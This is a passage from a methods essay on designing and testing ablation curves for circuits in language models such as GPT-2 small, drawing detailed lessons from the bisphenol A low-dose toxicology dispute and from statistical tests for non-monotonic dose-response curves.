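Using each pair's own midpoint (4, 1 and 1 in the table) gives every prompt a dose of exactly 0. The fraction k used earlier for graded weakening is (1 − λ)/2, so the series that ran to k = 4 ended at λ = −7. Ahmad and colleagues found that later components respond roughly in proportion to the dose between +1 and −1 and level off beyond −1, which is a good reason to stay within that range.

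If the partner prompt is neutral, like an IOI sentence with three unrelated names, −1 on this scale means no signal instead of an opposite one. A single λ also can't fully describe replacing a whole head's output with zeros or an average, because the output is a vector and these replacements usually lie off the line between its values on the two prompts. The midpoint between those values still works as a replacement.

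Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, derives a related result for an idealised network in which components' effects add up. Swapping in a partner's value changes the output in proportion to the component's contrast, and deleting the component changes it in proportion to its level. For pair A, the contrast is 2 and the level is 5. A neuron with activations of 0 and 4 would have a large contrast but a level of zero on the first prompt, so deleting it there would do nothing. The size of one effect does not limit the size of the other, so swapping and deleting can rank the same components differently even without compensation.

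### The order of removal

Most researchers remove components in order of importance score, but that can mean several things. In the invented model, removing only the promoter p lowers performance by 1 point, removing only the backup b leaves it unchanged, and removing only the suppressor s raises it by 1.5 points.

| Order | Intact | One removed | Two removed | All removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
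| Most helpful first (p, b, s) | 1.5 | 0.5 | −1.5 | 0 |
| Most harmful first (s, b, p) | 1.5 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Largest effect first, whatever its sign (s, p, b) | 1.5 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Average of all six orders | 1.5 | 1.67 | 1.17 | 0 |

The same network can produce a curve that falls and then recovers or one that rises and then falls, depending on whether the ranking uses the sign of the effect. A ranking from most to least helpful puts suppressors last, so performance tends to recover late. That recovery is real, but its position doesn't show how much of the network must be removed before performance improves.

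Scores from different methods also disagree. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* used two fast approximations to counterfactual ablation and found that their component scores for the same example had an average correlation of 0.36. The two methods' circuits for the same task had an overlap of 0.23, where 1 means identical, which was lower than the 0.56 overlap between one method's circuits for two different tasks. The order of removal under "most important first" therefore depends on the scoring method.

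Random orders, which don't depend on any score, usually give very different curves from good rankings, as Mueller and colleagues found when they used random scores as a control. For IOI in GPT-2 small, the gap between a circuit's faithfulness and 1, averaged across circuit sizes, was 0.75 with random scores and 0.02 with the best ranking. The average over many random orders estimates the general effect of removing a given number of components, but it can hide large turns in the individual curves, so those are worth plotting too. In the table, the average with two components removed is 1.17, although single orders reach −1.5 and 3 at that point.

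Removing functional groups one at a time, such as all the name movers and then all their backups, gives fewer points on the curve but tests a specific hypothesis. If the backups take over from the name movers, reversing the order should change the curve in a predictable way. Few studies appear to run several orders on one circuit, which is the only way to show whether a turn in the curve depends on the order.

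The sets removed in a series must also be nested, so that each contains everything removed before it. Search methods that fit a new circuit at every size don't guarantee this. Gao and colleagues found that learning which parts to keep gives much smaller circuits than ranking the parts by score. But when the choice is learned separately at each size, a component left out at one size may return at another. A line drawn through the results then connects different circuits, and a change in its direction may not be the effect of removing anything.

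### Heads, neurons, edges or features

The choice of unit determines how much of the network each step along the horizontal axis removes. The models examined in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* have 234 to 1,188 heads and MLP blocks, but 229,376 to 350,208 neurons. One MLP block contains thousands of neurons, so removing a block is a much bigger step than removing a neuron, and a count of "components removed" that treats heads and MLP blocks alike has steps of very uneven size. To make different units comparable, Mueller and colleagues count a component as all its outgoing edges, and a single neuron as a proportionate fraction of those edges.

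Removing an edge affects only one later component, whereas removing a head affects every component that uses its output. Researchers sometimes find a circuit of edges but test it by keeping every outgoing connection of each component in the circuit. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) found that this can inflate a circuit's accuracy by up to 85 percentage points compared with keeping only the chosen edges. Testing whole components can also lower a circuit's score. Wang and colleagues measured the IOI circuit's faithfulness at 87% by removing whole heads, but *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* found a median well over 100% when removing edges, which is closer to how Wang and colleagues had described the circuit.

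Removing smaller units doesn't always give a better curve. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* found that circuits of heads and MLP blocks were largely the same from one example to the next, but that removing one task's circuit damaged other tasks about as much as its own. Circuits of neurons were much more specific to their task, but few neurons recurred across examples. A meaningful order for removing neurons therefore has to be based on more prompts.

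Features are directions in a layer's activity that a separate tool, such as a sparse autoencoder, has learned to pick out. They are often easier to interpret than neurons, but the tool reconstructs the layer imperfectly. Grant and colleagues found that the reconstructions alone shift the network away from its normal states. Unless the researcher adds back what the reconstruction misses, the network is already damaged at the start of the curve, before any feature is removed.

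### What to measure

The logit difference suits ablation curves because it has a sign and no upper limit. Probability is capped at 100%, so large changes in the logit difference barely affect it near the top. If the only possible answers are two names, cutting the logit difference by a third, from 6 to 4, lowers the right name's probability only from 99.8% to 98.2%. Accuracy is coarser still, because on a given prompt it changes only when the top answer switches between right and wrong. It can stay the same when the logit difference falls from 3.5 to 0.5, and go from 0 to 100% when the difference rises from −0.1 to 0.1.

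The logit difference leaves out all tokens except the two names, and it can rise because the wrong name's logit fell. Recording the two logits separately shows whether this happened.

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence covers the whole vocabulary. It measures how far the ablated model's probabilities are from the intact model's, but not whether the change is for better or worse. It can turn even when the logit difference falls steadily. Suppose that "Mary", "John" and "the" are the only possible tokens:

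| | Logits (Mary, John, the) | Logit difference | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact | 2, 0, 0 | 2 | 0 |
| One removed | 1.5, 0, 5 | 1.5 | 2.66 |
| Two removed | 1, 0, 0 | 1 | 0.10 |

The first removal makes "the" very likely and the second reverses this, while the preference for "Mary" declines throughout. The divergence correctly shows a disturbance and a recovery, but neither involves the choice between the names.

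A distance based on the logit difference itself can also add turns. The invented model scores 1.5 when intact, then 3, 2 and 0 as s, p and b are removed in that order. The distances from the intact score are 0, 1.5, 0.5 and 1.5. The score turns once, at its peak, but the distance turns again as the score falls past its intact value. Mueller and colleagues use both a signed measure, the area under the faithfulness curve, and an unsigned one, the area between the curve and 1. The signed curve should come first when studying turns.

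The order of averaging also affects the score. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* found substantially higher scores for the IOI circuit when it computed a percentage for each prompt and then averaged the percentages than when it divided one average by the other. Some prompts scored tens of thousands of percent, which can happen when the intact model's logit difference is close to zero.

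### Faithfulness above 1

The formula for normalised faithfulness implies that

f(C) − 1 = [m(C) − m(N)] / [m(N) − m(∅)]

If the full network N scores higher than the empty one, faithfulness exceeds 1 exactly when the circuit alone scores higher than N. In that case, ablating everything outside the circuit raised the score, so the ablated part was suppressive on balance. In the invented model, the promoter and backup score 3 without the suppressor, while the full network scores 1.5, so faithfulness is 2.

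Real values can be larger. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a faithfulness of 3.48 in the small model Pythia-70m, for a circuit that handles one type of ambiguous sentence. Adding weaker components to the study's circuits brought faithfulness closer to 1, but not monotonically.

The outcome measure can hide such cases. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) note in *Sparse Transformer* that faithfulness can exceed 1 for this reason, but they define faithfulness as a ratio of probabilities. In their main example, the intact model gives the right word a probability of 0.98, so the ratio can't go above 1.02 however strong the suppression is.

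High faithfulness is weak evidence that a circuit is the real mechanism. *Beyond Transfer Accuracy* (2026) tested sets of heads in a Llama model with zero ablation. A comparison set labelled "near-zero" scored 69.9 on faithfulness, higher than the proposed circuit's 64.0, but removing it did about a third as much damage (5.6 against 16.0). The study suggests redundancy, or the removal of heads that interfere, as explanations. A value above 1 can come from suppression by the removed heads or from a replacement that happens to favour the right answer. Repeating the measurement with another replacement helps to tell the two apart.

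### Recommended defaults

| Choice | Default | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement value | The midpoint of each prompt pair, or the mean over closely matched prompts if there are no pairs | The midpoint gives every prompt the same dose; matched means keep what the prompts have in common |
| Second replacement | Repeat the whole curve with counterfactual values, and with zeros if constant contributions matter | A turn that appears with only one replacement may come from that replacement |
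| Dose | Report the spread of λ across prompts for single neurons | A mean dose of zero can hide strong doses in both directions |
| Order | One signed ranking, its reverse and a set of random orders, plus functional groups if the circuit has them | This separates the effect of the amount removed from the effect of particular components |
| Unit | The unit in which the circuit was proposed | Testing edges as whole components can inflate or lower the score |
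| Outcome | The mean logit difference, uncapped, with both logits recorded | It keeps the direction of change and has no ceiling |
| Second outcome | KL divergence | It reveals damage outside the two answers |

If computing time is short, the second replacement and the reversed order should be the last checks dropped. Each requires one extra curve, and either can show that the researcher's choices caused a turn in the curve.

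## Choosing the range, spacing and controls: the bisphenol A dispute

After settling the components, their order and the stand-in values, a researcher still has to choose how many points on the curve to measure, how far apart, over what range and against what controls. Toxicologists have argued about the same choices for more than two decades in studies of bisphenol A (BPA), a chemical used in hard plastics and the linings of food cans. BPA weakly mimics the hormone oestrogen. Some scientists believe it does harm at doses far below those in standard tests, and others doubt it. Much of their disagreement is about what counts as a well-designed experiment.

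### Testing high and calculating downwards

A standard animal test uses a few high doses. Toxicologists look for the lowest dose that does harm and the highest that doesn't, called the no-observed-adverse-effect level. They divide one of these by safety factors, which allow for differences between species and between people, and treat the result as safe for humans. For BPA, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) divided the lowest harmful dose then known, 50,000 micrograms (µg), by 1,000 to get 50 µg. (All doses here are per kilogram of body weight per day.) Laboratories rarely test the calculated dose.

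This works if the curve is monotonic. If it turns below the lowest dose tested, no analysis of the high doses will reveal the turn. *A Clash of Old and New Scientific Concepts in Toxicity* (2009) gives an example with DEHP, a chemical that softens plastics. A high dose raised the activity of an oestrogen-making enzyme in the brains of newborn male rats, and a dose 100 times lower had no apparent effect. The experimenters then tried lower doses than an ordinary test would include, and at one thirty-seventh of the apparent no-effect dose, the enzyme's activity fell significantly.

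Turns inside the tested range are also easy to miss with few doses. The National Research Council's *Review of the Environmental Protection Agency's State-of-the-Science Evaluation* (2014) calls three dose groups and a control inadequate for identifying complex curves. The EPA had concluded that non-monotonic responses were unlikely to make its tests mischaracterise hormone-disrupting chemicals. The Council found no analysis to support that conclusion.

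### A low-dose effect is a different claim from a turn

A low-dose effect may lie on an ordinary rising curve that starts at a lower dose than anyone had thought. A non-monotonic curve changes direction, and it can do so entirely at high doses. In an ablation series, a large loss from removing a single head would resemble a low-dose effect, even if the curve never changed direction. If performance recovered between the removal of the 100th and 144th heads, the curve would be non-monotonic, but the change in direction would occur at the equivalent of a high dose.

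"Low" also has several meanings. Vandenberg and colleagues (2012), in *Hormones and endocrine-disrupting chemicals*, list definitions that give very different limits for BPA.

| Definition of a low dose | Upper limit for BPA (µg) |
|---|---|
| Within the range of typical human exposure | 5 |
| Gives animals blood levels like those in people | About 400 |
| Below the lowest dose known to do harm | 50,000 |

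Two people can therefore disagree about whether BPA has low-dose effects while accepting all the same data.

### The case for low-dose effects, and the reply

Vandenberg and colleagues argue that most, if not all, hormone-disrupting chemicals probably have low-dose effects, and that toxicologists should expect non-monotonic curves from them unless the data show otherwise. One of their best examples is tamoxifen, a breast cancer drug. At the concentrations doctors aim for, it stops oestrogen-dependent tumours from growing. At lower concentrations it stimulates them, and some patients get worse for a time while the drug builds up in their blood. At very high concentrations it is toxic. Dividing the toxic threshold by three or four tenfold safety factors would give a "safe" concentration in the range that makes tumours grow.

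Tamoxifen shows that the danger is real, but one drug can't show how common such curves are. Several studies found that small doses of BPA before or soon after birth altered the prostate in rodents, and about nine found no effect. Vandenberg and colleagues rejected all nine because they lacked an adequate positive control, a treatment that should produce the effect, included to show that the experiment could have detected it. Three of the studies had none, three used a strong synthetic oestrogen that had no effect either, one gave an oral dose of a hormone that barely works when swallowed, and two used doses that were too high.

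Asking for a positive control is reasonable when a study finds no effect, because the animals may have been insensitive. But the review didn't require one from studies that found an effect. A rule that removes only negative results will make a mixed literature look more consistent than it is, particularly if some of the positive results are due to chance. Rhomberg and Goodman replied in *Low-dose effects and nonmonotonic dose–responses of endocrine disrupting chemicals* (2012) that the review offered anecdotes, cited studies selectively and treated any statistically significant association as evidence that a chemical does harm. Rhomberg was a consultant to the American Chemistry Council, which represents manufacturers.

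### CLARITY-BPA

To settle the dispute, US agencies set up a joint programme with academic laboratories, the Consortium Linking Academic and Regulatory Insights on BPA Toxicity (CLARITY-BPA). Its core study followed regulatory guidelines, and fourteen university groups examined other outcomes in animals raised under the same conditions. According to EFSA's *Re-evaluation of the risks to public health* (2023), the university researchers did not know which dose each animal had received.

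In the core design described by Badding, Aly and Sondenheimer in *Determining a NOAEL for the consortium linking academic and regulatory insights* (2025), pregnant rats received BPA through a feeding tube, and their pups received it directly from the day after birth. Dosing stopped at weaning for some pups and continued for life for others, and researchers examined animals from both groups at one and two years. The five doses ranged from 2.5 to 25,000 µg, each ten times the last. A control group received the carrier liquid without BPA, and two positive control groups received ethinyl oestradiol, a potent synthetic oestrogen. The programme also monitored the cages and other housing materials for stray BPA (*NIEHS/FDA CLARITY-BPA research program update*, 2015).

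The core study's investigators found no clear harm below 25,000 µg. Some groups at lower doses differed significantly from the controls, but the differences did not grow with the dose, sometimes appeared at only one dose, and formed no consistent pattern across organs, ages or lengths of exposure. The investigators thought BPA might have caused the changes seen at 25,000 µg in the female reproductive tract and the male pituitary gland. The higher dose of ethinyl oestradiol produced clear effects in females.

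Ovary weights at one year show how hard such results can be to interpret. Each figure is the mean, in milligrams, for 17 to 22 animals.

| BPA dose (µg) | 0 | 2.5 | 25 | 250 | 2,500 | 25,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dosed until weaning | 157 | 149 | 148 | 147 | 147 | 136 |
| Dosed for life | 140 | 147 | 142 | 138 | 140 | 140 |

Among rats dosed until weaning, those given the highest dose had ovaries 21 mg lighter than the controls', a significant difference. But the two control groups, neither of which received BPA, differed from each other by 17 mg. Badding and colleagues conclude that unusually heavy ovaries in the control group probably produced the result. That is plausible for the weights, but the same high-dose rats also had more ovarian cysts, which the researchers accept might be due to BPA. They judge none of the changes harmful and propose 25,000 µg, the study's highest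 dose, as the no-observed-adverse-effect level. Two of them work for a consultancy and the third for Covestro, a plastics manufacturer.

Several university groups reported effects at much lower doses. One found that the structure of the mammary gland changed abruptly between 25 and 250 µg. Others reported non-monotonic responses in birth weight and in chemical marks on sperm DNA. *A comprehensive review on the carcinogenic potential of bisphenol A* (2021) notes that one group concluded BPA could raise the risk of prostate cancer with age, and that another found no significant change in the make-up of the immune system. Heindel and colleagues combined eight of the academic studies in 2020 and concluded that BPA could harm several organs, that many effects appeared at 2.5 µg, and that many responses were non-monotonic.

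The two sides disagree partly because they measured different things. The core study covered outcomes that regulators normally use, such as tumours, tissue damage and organ weights, while the university groups often looked at finer structure or molecular changes, which may or may not lead to disease. They also interpret an effect at a single middle dose differently. The core investigators treated the lack of a larger effect at higher doses as evidence that BPA wasn't the cause. Someone who expects non-monotonic curves would object that this assumes the curve is monotonic, which is the point in dispute. But requiring consistency across doses also guards against chance findings. If each of five doses has an independent 5% chance of a false alarm, about 23% of the outcomes that BPA doesn't affect will show at least one, and CLARITY measured a great many outcomes.

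The positive control didn't settle whether the rats were sensitive enough. Vandenberg and colleagues had argued that a positive control must work at a dose low enough to match the strength of the chemical under test. A clear response to the higher dose of a potent oestrogen shows the rats could respond to oestrogen, but it is weaker evidence that they would have responded to a small dose of BPA.

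### EFSA's two verdicts

In EFSA's *Opinion on the impact of non-monotonic dose responses*, More, Benford and colleagues (2021) reviewed reports of non-monotonic effects, partly with six statistical and visual checks. They found no clear indications of non-monotonicity for BPA. Many of the studies had only two or three dose groups besides the control, and the effects were often small.

| Reported non-monotonic effect | Objection |
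|---|---|
| Fat deposits in mice exposed before birth | One study had only two dose groups, and random fluctuation could explain the other |
| Sperm quality | Curves from a mouse study and a rat study turned in opposite directions, and the core study showed no turn |
| Mammary tumours in mice bred to develop them | Groups ranged from 37 to 94 animals, and regulators don't base limits on such mice alone |
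| Birth weight in CLARITY | The turn depended on excluding a few animals as outliers, and no difference remained at later ages |
| Mammary gland structure in CLARITY | One dose group, at 25 µg, seemed to produce the whole effect |

Vandenberg and colleagues had called the tumour study an excellent example of a non-monotonic curve.

The mammary gland result is the most useful one for ablation research. The university group had modelled its data with a function that jumps between 25 and 250 µg. More and colleagues object that the group seemed to have placed the jump there after looking at the data, which makes the usual significance test invalid. They fitted more conventional curves to the measure with the strongest overall difference between groups (p = 0.03). Neither a straight line (p = 0.76) nor a quadratic (p = 0.23) fitted significantly. A more flexible curve did, but only when it was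 flexible enough to fit the noise. They say that a replication, or a clear biological reason for the pattern, could change their conclusion.

The Food Packaging Forum (2021), a Swiss charity concerned with chemicals in packaging, had objected that EFSA's draft reported "no indications" for BPA even though the draft itself mentioned some. The final version has "no clear indications". The charity also complained that EFSA wanted a biological explanation for non-monotonic results, although assessors don't usually require one for monotonic results.

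In 2023 EFSA cut its limit for BPA 20,000-fold, from 4 micrograms to 0.2 nanograms. It based the new limit on an increase in one type of immune cell in mice. This is a low-dose effect and doesn't require the dose-response curve to change direction, so EFSA's two verdicts are compatible. But the 2023 limit is again a calculated dose, and the lowest dose CLARITY tested was 12,500 times higher.

The European Commission followed in December 2024 with a ban on BPA in materials that touch food. It gave most products until July 2026 to comply and a few until January 2028. Badding and colleagues report that agencies in North America, Australia and Asia instead see no significant risk in current dietary exposure of up to 0.5 µg, 2,500 times EFSA's limit. *Implications of Endocrine-Disrupting Chemicals for Human Health* (2026) describes the interpretation of low-dose effects as debated and recommends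 judging each chemical separately.

### How many steps to take

The toxicologists' main difficulty was adding doses, which is hardly a problem for ablation. An extra dose in CLARITY meant many more rats and up to two years of work, whereas an extra ablation step means running the prompts again. Removing GPT-2 small's 144 heads one at a time, on 1,000 prompts, takes 145,000 runs including those of the intact network, which is a small job for one modern graphics processor. A researcher can therefore measure the effects of light ablations directly instead of extrapolating from a few heavy ones.

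Larger models, or smaller components, need a coarser grid. In a model with 350,208 neurons, removing 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on covers the early part of the curve well, but the last doubling, from 131,072 to 262,144, skips more than a third of the network. A turn there would be missed, just as a toxicologist would miss one below the lowest dose tested. It is better to space the points from both ends, removing 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 131,072 neurons, then keeping 131,072, 65,536 and so on down to 1. Adding the midpoint, the intact network and the fully ablated network gives 39 points.

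Where the coarse curve appears to turn, the next step is to measure more points between the existing ones. If a dip is w components wide and the points are s components apart, at least w/s of them (rounded down) will fall inside it. To guarantee three points in a dip 12 heads wide, the spacing must be four heads or fewer.

Toxicologists are right to distrust a turn in a curve that depends on one dose, because an animal's response should change fairly smoothly as the dose rises. The same distrust makes sense when a researcher gradually weakens one component, but less so when each step removes a different component, since removing one strong suppressor can produce a real jump in a single step. A researcher can test such a jump by removing the same component at other points in the series and repeating the measurement on new prompts.

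### Fixing the range beforehand

The range should normally run from the intact network to the removal of every candidate component. If that takes too much compute, the researcher should decide where to stop before seeing any results, because the stopping point can determine the conclusion. A series that stopped after removing the 26 heads of the IOI circuit would not show the recovery that comes with removing all 144.

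For a single component, +1 to −1 on the dose scale introduced earlier is a sensible range. Anyone who tests doses outside this range should say so and report any turn found there separately. Otherwise "the curve is non-monotonic" will become as ambiguous as "BPA has low-dose effects". A useful claim includes where the curve turns (for example, between 30 and 50 of 144 heads removed), the order of removal and the stand-in value.

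It also helps to write down the outcome measure, the removal orders and the first grid in advance. Adding points later is fine, but their positions will be chosen in response to the data, as the jump in the mammary gland analysis was. The simplest protection is to explore on one set of prompts and then measure any suspected turn on a separate set.

### Controls

Most of CLARITY's controls have a counterpart in ablation.

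| Control in CLARITY | Counterpart in ablation | Problem it can reveal or prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Animals given the carrier liquid without BPA | Replace each component's output with its own unchanged value | Faulty code, if the score changes |
| Monitoring of housing for stray BPA | Keep the test prompts out of the data used for rankings and average values | A ranking fitted to the test prompts |
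| Ethinyl oestradiol | A network with a known circuit and a known turn | A method that can't detect turns |

The most important control is random removal, which has no close equivalent in CLARITY. At each step, the researcher removes the same number of components as in the main experiment but chooses them at random, ideally from the same layers and of the same type as those in the main experiment. This shows how much damage and recovery comes from disturbing the network at all. If random removals produce a dip and a recovery in the same place, the turn is poor evidence about the proposed circuit. One random series isn't enough, because random series differ from one another, as CLARITY's two control groups did.

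Transformers compiled from short programs are convenient for the known-circuit control, but in most of those that Vaidyanathan and colleagues checked, the components interacted too little to test for a turn caused by interaction. It would help to also reproduce a turn that others have already measured, such as the one between 26 and 144 heads in GPT-2 small, and to create an artificial suppressor by subtracting a fixed amount from the correct answer's score whenever a chosen component is present. By the same argument as for ethinyl oestradiol, that amount should be the smallest the researcher would want to detect, because a method that detects a planted effect of 3 logits might still miss a real one of 0.3.

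### What counts as one observation

Pups from the same litter share a mother and a womb, so toxicologists usually treat the litter as the independent unit instead of the pup. Prompts that come from the same template are similar. "When Mary and John went to the store" and "When Anna and Peter went to the store" differ only in their names, and an ablation will probably affect them alike. A thousand such prompts contain much less information than a thousand unrelated ones. Roughly,

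effective number = n / [1 + (m − 1)ρ]

where n is the number of prompts, m the number from each template, and ρ the correlation between the ablation's effects on two prompts from the same template. With 1,000 prompts from ten templates and a correlation of only 0.1, the effective number is 1000/10.9, or about 92. A confidence interval that ignores the templates would be less than a third of the proper width. Writing more templates helps more than putting more names into the old ones.

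The steps of a series aren't independent, because they use the same prompts. This helps when comparing two steps, since differences between prompts cancel out. But an unusual set of prompts can bend the whole curve, so a smooth dip over 20 consecutive steps doesn't count as 20 separate confirmations.

### Replication

The opposite results for sperm quality show why a single series isn't enough, however many steps it has. Ablation results need replication at three levels. Repeating the ablation with new prompts and templates tests whether the turn belongs to the task or to one way of phrasing it. Repeating it on models trained in the same way from different random seeds tests whether the turn is an accident of one training run. Repeating it on other model families tests whether the turn is general, which even a thousand prompts on GPT-2 small can't show.

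Head 9.9 in one model has no particular relation to head 9.9 in a model trained with another seed. Replicating the result therefore means repeating the whole procedure, including the search for the circuit and the ranking, and then comparing the curves by functional group or by the fraction of the network removed. The researcher should settle the procedure on the first model and not keep adjusting it on later models to make the turn reappear.

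If the curve doesn't turn in a second model, the first result may still be correct. Vandenberg and colleagues made the same point about rats, since some strains respond far less to oestrogen than others. But this argument can excuse any failure to replicate, so it needs independent support. The second model should first pass the positive control, with a planted suppressor of the same size. If it passes and its curve still doesn't turn, the claim should be limited to the first model.

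## Testing whether a turn in the curve is real

A curve that never rises needs no test for a turn. When Gong and colleagues weakened the name movers in GPT-2 small in four equal steps, the logit difference on IOI fell at every step, from 2.583 to 2.502, 2.441, 2.398 and 2.357. If a curve does change direction, More and colleagues recommend first checking that the outcome changes with dose by more than chance would produce, then examining the shape. The shape is harder to establish, because a monotonic and a non-monotonic curve often fit the same data about equally well. Interpretability researchers have had little practice with such tests. *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) notes that they seldom report any uncertainty for the circuits they find.

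### Six checkpoints from toxicology

In a 2016 review commissioned by EFSA, Beausoleil and colleagues assessed the evidence for non-monotonic responses to substances in food. Varret, Beronius and colleagues published the journal version in 2018 as *Evaluating the evidence for non-monotonic dose-response relationships*. According to EFSA's *Update on non-monotonic dose response*, the search began with about 10,000 studies. The reviewers kept 49 relevant and reliable animal studies containing 202 data sets, of which they could analyse 179. They required at least five dose groups and a control, reasoning that fewer can't provide evidence of a turn. They then asked six questions about each data set.

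| Checkpoint | Question | Method |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Could random variation around a flat line explain the pattern? | Significance test |
| 2 | Could random variation around a monotonic curve explain it? | Significance test |
| 3 | Could a single outlying dose group explain it? | Inspecting the plot and its confidence intervals |
| 4 | Is the effect in one of the directions smaller than 5%? | Same |
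| 5 | Is the curve steeper than is biologically realistic? | Same |
| 6 | Does the curve have more or fewer than two directions? | Same |

A data set passes a checkpoint when the answer is no. Ten of the 179 data sets (6%) passed all six checkpoints, and another 36 (20%) passed five. In most of the others, a single outlying dose group had probably produced the apparent turn. Varret and colleagues wanted even the ten to be replicated, since an accident in one experiment can affect several dose groups.

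The 94% figure is not the share of reported turns that are false, because the search picked up any study that discussed non-monotonic responses, including some that found none. One study of BPA, for example, was included although it reported no non-monotonic results. The review also left out hormones and pharmaceuticals, where such curves may be more common.

The third checkpoint rejects some real effects, because any experiment with only one dose past the peak fails it, however large the effect. In one experiment, caffeine made mice more active at every dose except the highest. With only that dose past the peak, the data set failed, although pharmacologists have a good explanation for the pattern. Low doses block a receptor that restrains movement, and high doses act on other targets as well. A failure is therefore better treated as a reason to test more doses than as evidence that the curve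 is monotonic.

### Resampling the published results

Chevillotte and colleagues (2017) reanalysed the same studies by simulation. According to More and colleagues, the method generates 10,000 artificial curves from each real one. For each one, a program draws new values for every dose group to match the published figures, tests which doses differ significantly, and classifies the curve as flat, rising, falling, U-shaped, inverted-U-shaped or more complex. If 8,000 of the curves are U-shaped, the data set has an 80% "probability" of a U-shape.

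This simulation is convenient for old studies whose raw data are unavailable. The percentage it gives is roughly how often a repeat of the experiment would find a significant turn if the original averages were exactly right. It is not the probability that the true curve turns, because a dip that arose by chance in the original experiment will reappear in many of the artificial curves.

The shape of the curve also depends on how the program draws its values. For heart rate two hours after a dose of plant alkaloids, ordinary random draws gave a U-shape in 66% of curves. Latin hypercube sampling, which spreads the draws evenly over each distribution, gave one in 99.98%. Spreading the draws evenly keeps the average of each artificial group close to the published one, which probably explains the higher percentage. For birth weight in CLARITY, the most common shape changed with the sampling method.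 Random draws gave an inverted U in 59% of curves and a steady rise in 25%, while Latin hypercube sampling gave an inverted U in 46% and a steady rise in 54%.

The checkpoints, the resampling and the judgement of EFSA's experts sometimes disagree.

| Data set | Checkpoints passed | Resampling (random draws) | Experts' view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caffeine and movement in mice | 5 | 99% non-monotonic | A real turn with a known explanation |
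| Acetonitrile and a brain enzyme in mice | 5 | 100% non-monotonic | A turn, but the explanation is uncertain |
| Alpha-HCH (a by-product of insecticide manufacture) and abnormal liver patches in rats | 5 | 77% non-monotonic | No turn |
| Triclosan (an antibacterial) and a thyroid hormone in rats | 5 | 56% monotonic | A turn, but due to one dose group |
| Methylmercury and a stress protein in rats | 6 | 72% non-monotonic | A turn, but general poisoning could explain the fall at high doses |

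The first four data sets failed the third checkpoint, yet their resampling results range from near-certainty of a turn to slight evidence against one. More et al. conclude that there is no gold standard and that relying on a single method can mislead.

### A worked series

In a made-up example, a researcher removes a network's heads in a fixed order and measures the mean logit difference at seven steps. Each mean has a standard error of 0.15, the typical error from testing only a sample of prompts.

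| Heads removed | 0% | 10% | 20% | 40% | 60% | 80% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean logit difference | 3.5 | 3.1 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 0.3 |

The score falls, recovers between 40% and 60%, and falls again. If the errors at the two steps are independent, the rise divided by its standard error is

z = (1.7 − 1.2) / √(0.15² + 0.15²) = 0.5 / 0.212 ≈ 2.4

Taken alone, this rise would be significant, with a p-value of about 0.02. But the researcher noticed it only after looking at the whole curve, and a rise between any of the six pairs of neighbouring steps would have attracted the same attention. The simplest adjustment, the Bonferroni correction, divides the usual threshold of 0.05 by six. A result then needs a z of at least 2.64 to be significant, and this rise falls short of that.

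It also fails the third checkpoint. Without the 40% step, the series falls steadily from 3.5 to 3.1, 2.4, 1.7, 1.6 and 0.3. Leaving out a point is a useful check, but it doesn't justify deleting the point for good. *A Strategy to Model Nonmonotonic Dose-Response Curve and Estimate IC50* describes how analysts routinely delete such points so that a standard curve will fit. In one of its examples, low concentrations of an HIV drug stimulated a mutant strain of the virus. Deleting those measurements would have hidden the stimulation and left only two points to fit.

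Resampling makes the rise look more convincing but adds no new evidence, because its results follow directly from the z of 2.4. The score would be higher at 60% removal than at 40% in about 99% of resampled curves, and the rise would be significant without correction in about 65%.

### Pairing by prompt

The calculation above treats the two steps as if the researcher had tested them on different prompts. Because they share the same prompts, much of the variation cancels out in the difference between them:

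SE(difference) = √(SE₁² + SE₂² − 2ρ·SE₁·SE₂)

Here ρ is the correlation between the scores at the two steps. If it is 0.86, the standard error of the difference falls from 0.21 to 0.08, and z rises to 0.5/0.08, or about 6.3, which is far beyond the corrected threshold. In practice, the researcher doesn't need to calculate ρ and can simply subtract the two scores for each prompt, then find the mean and standard error of these differences. With 350 independent prompts whose differences have a standard deviation of 1.5, the standard error is 0.08.

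Overlapping error bars are poor evidence against a turn in an ablation curve, because a different analysis of the same data can still detect one. Readers can't repeat that analysis from a published curve with error bars on each point, so researchers should publish the scores for each prompt.

Pairing removes most of the doubt about sampling, but it can't show the curve's shape between the measured steps, so the next measurements should be at 30% and 50%.

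| Score at 30% | Score at 50% | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | 1.5 | A broad trough, with its lowest point near 40% |
| 2.2 | 1.75 | A narrow dip that only the 40% step reveals |
| 0.9 | 1.5 | A broad trough whose lowest point comes before 40% |

A narrow dip can be as real as a broad one, but the two need different explanations. In a network with 144 heads, the range from 30% to 50% covers about 29 of them. If the dip is narrow, one helpful head and one harmful head within that range may account for all of it, and the researcher can find them by removing heads one at a time. A broad dip would suggest that many heads contribute. A narrow dip could also come from a mistake in the code, such as removing the wrong set of heads at one step, and testing more prompts would not reveal it.

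### Comparing the data with the best monotonic curve

Testing neighbouring pairs wastes information when a recovery is spread over several steps. An alternative is to find the declining curve that comes closest to the data and measure how far away the data still are. This is isotonic regression. *Inference for Monotone Trends Under Dependence* (2014) defines it as a projection: of all the sequences that never change direction, it picks the one nearest to the observations. For a declining curve, it chooses fitted values m₁ ≥ m₂ ≥ … ≥ mₖ that minimise

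T = Σ (yᵢ − mᵢ)² / SEᵢ²

where yᵢ is the mean score at step i. *Isotonic regression for metallic microstructure data* (2020) weights the group means in the same way, so that precise measurements count for more.

The calculation can be done by hand. Wherever a later value is higher than an earlier one, replace both with their average, and continue until no rise remains. In the worked series, 1.2 and 1.7 become 1.45. The next value, 1.6, is still higher, so all three become 1.5. The closest declining curve is therefore 3.5, 3.1, 2.4, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 0.3, and

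T = (0.3² + 0.2² + 0.1²) / 0.15² = 6.2

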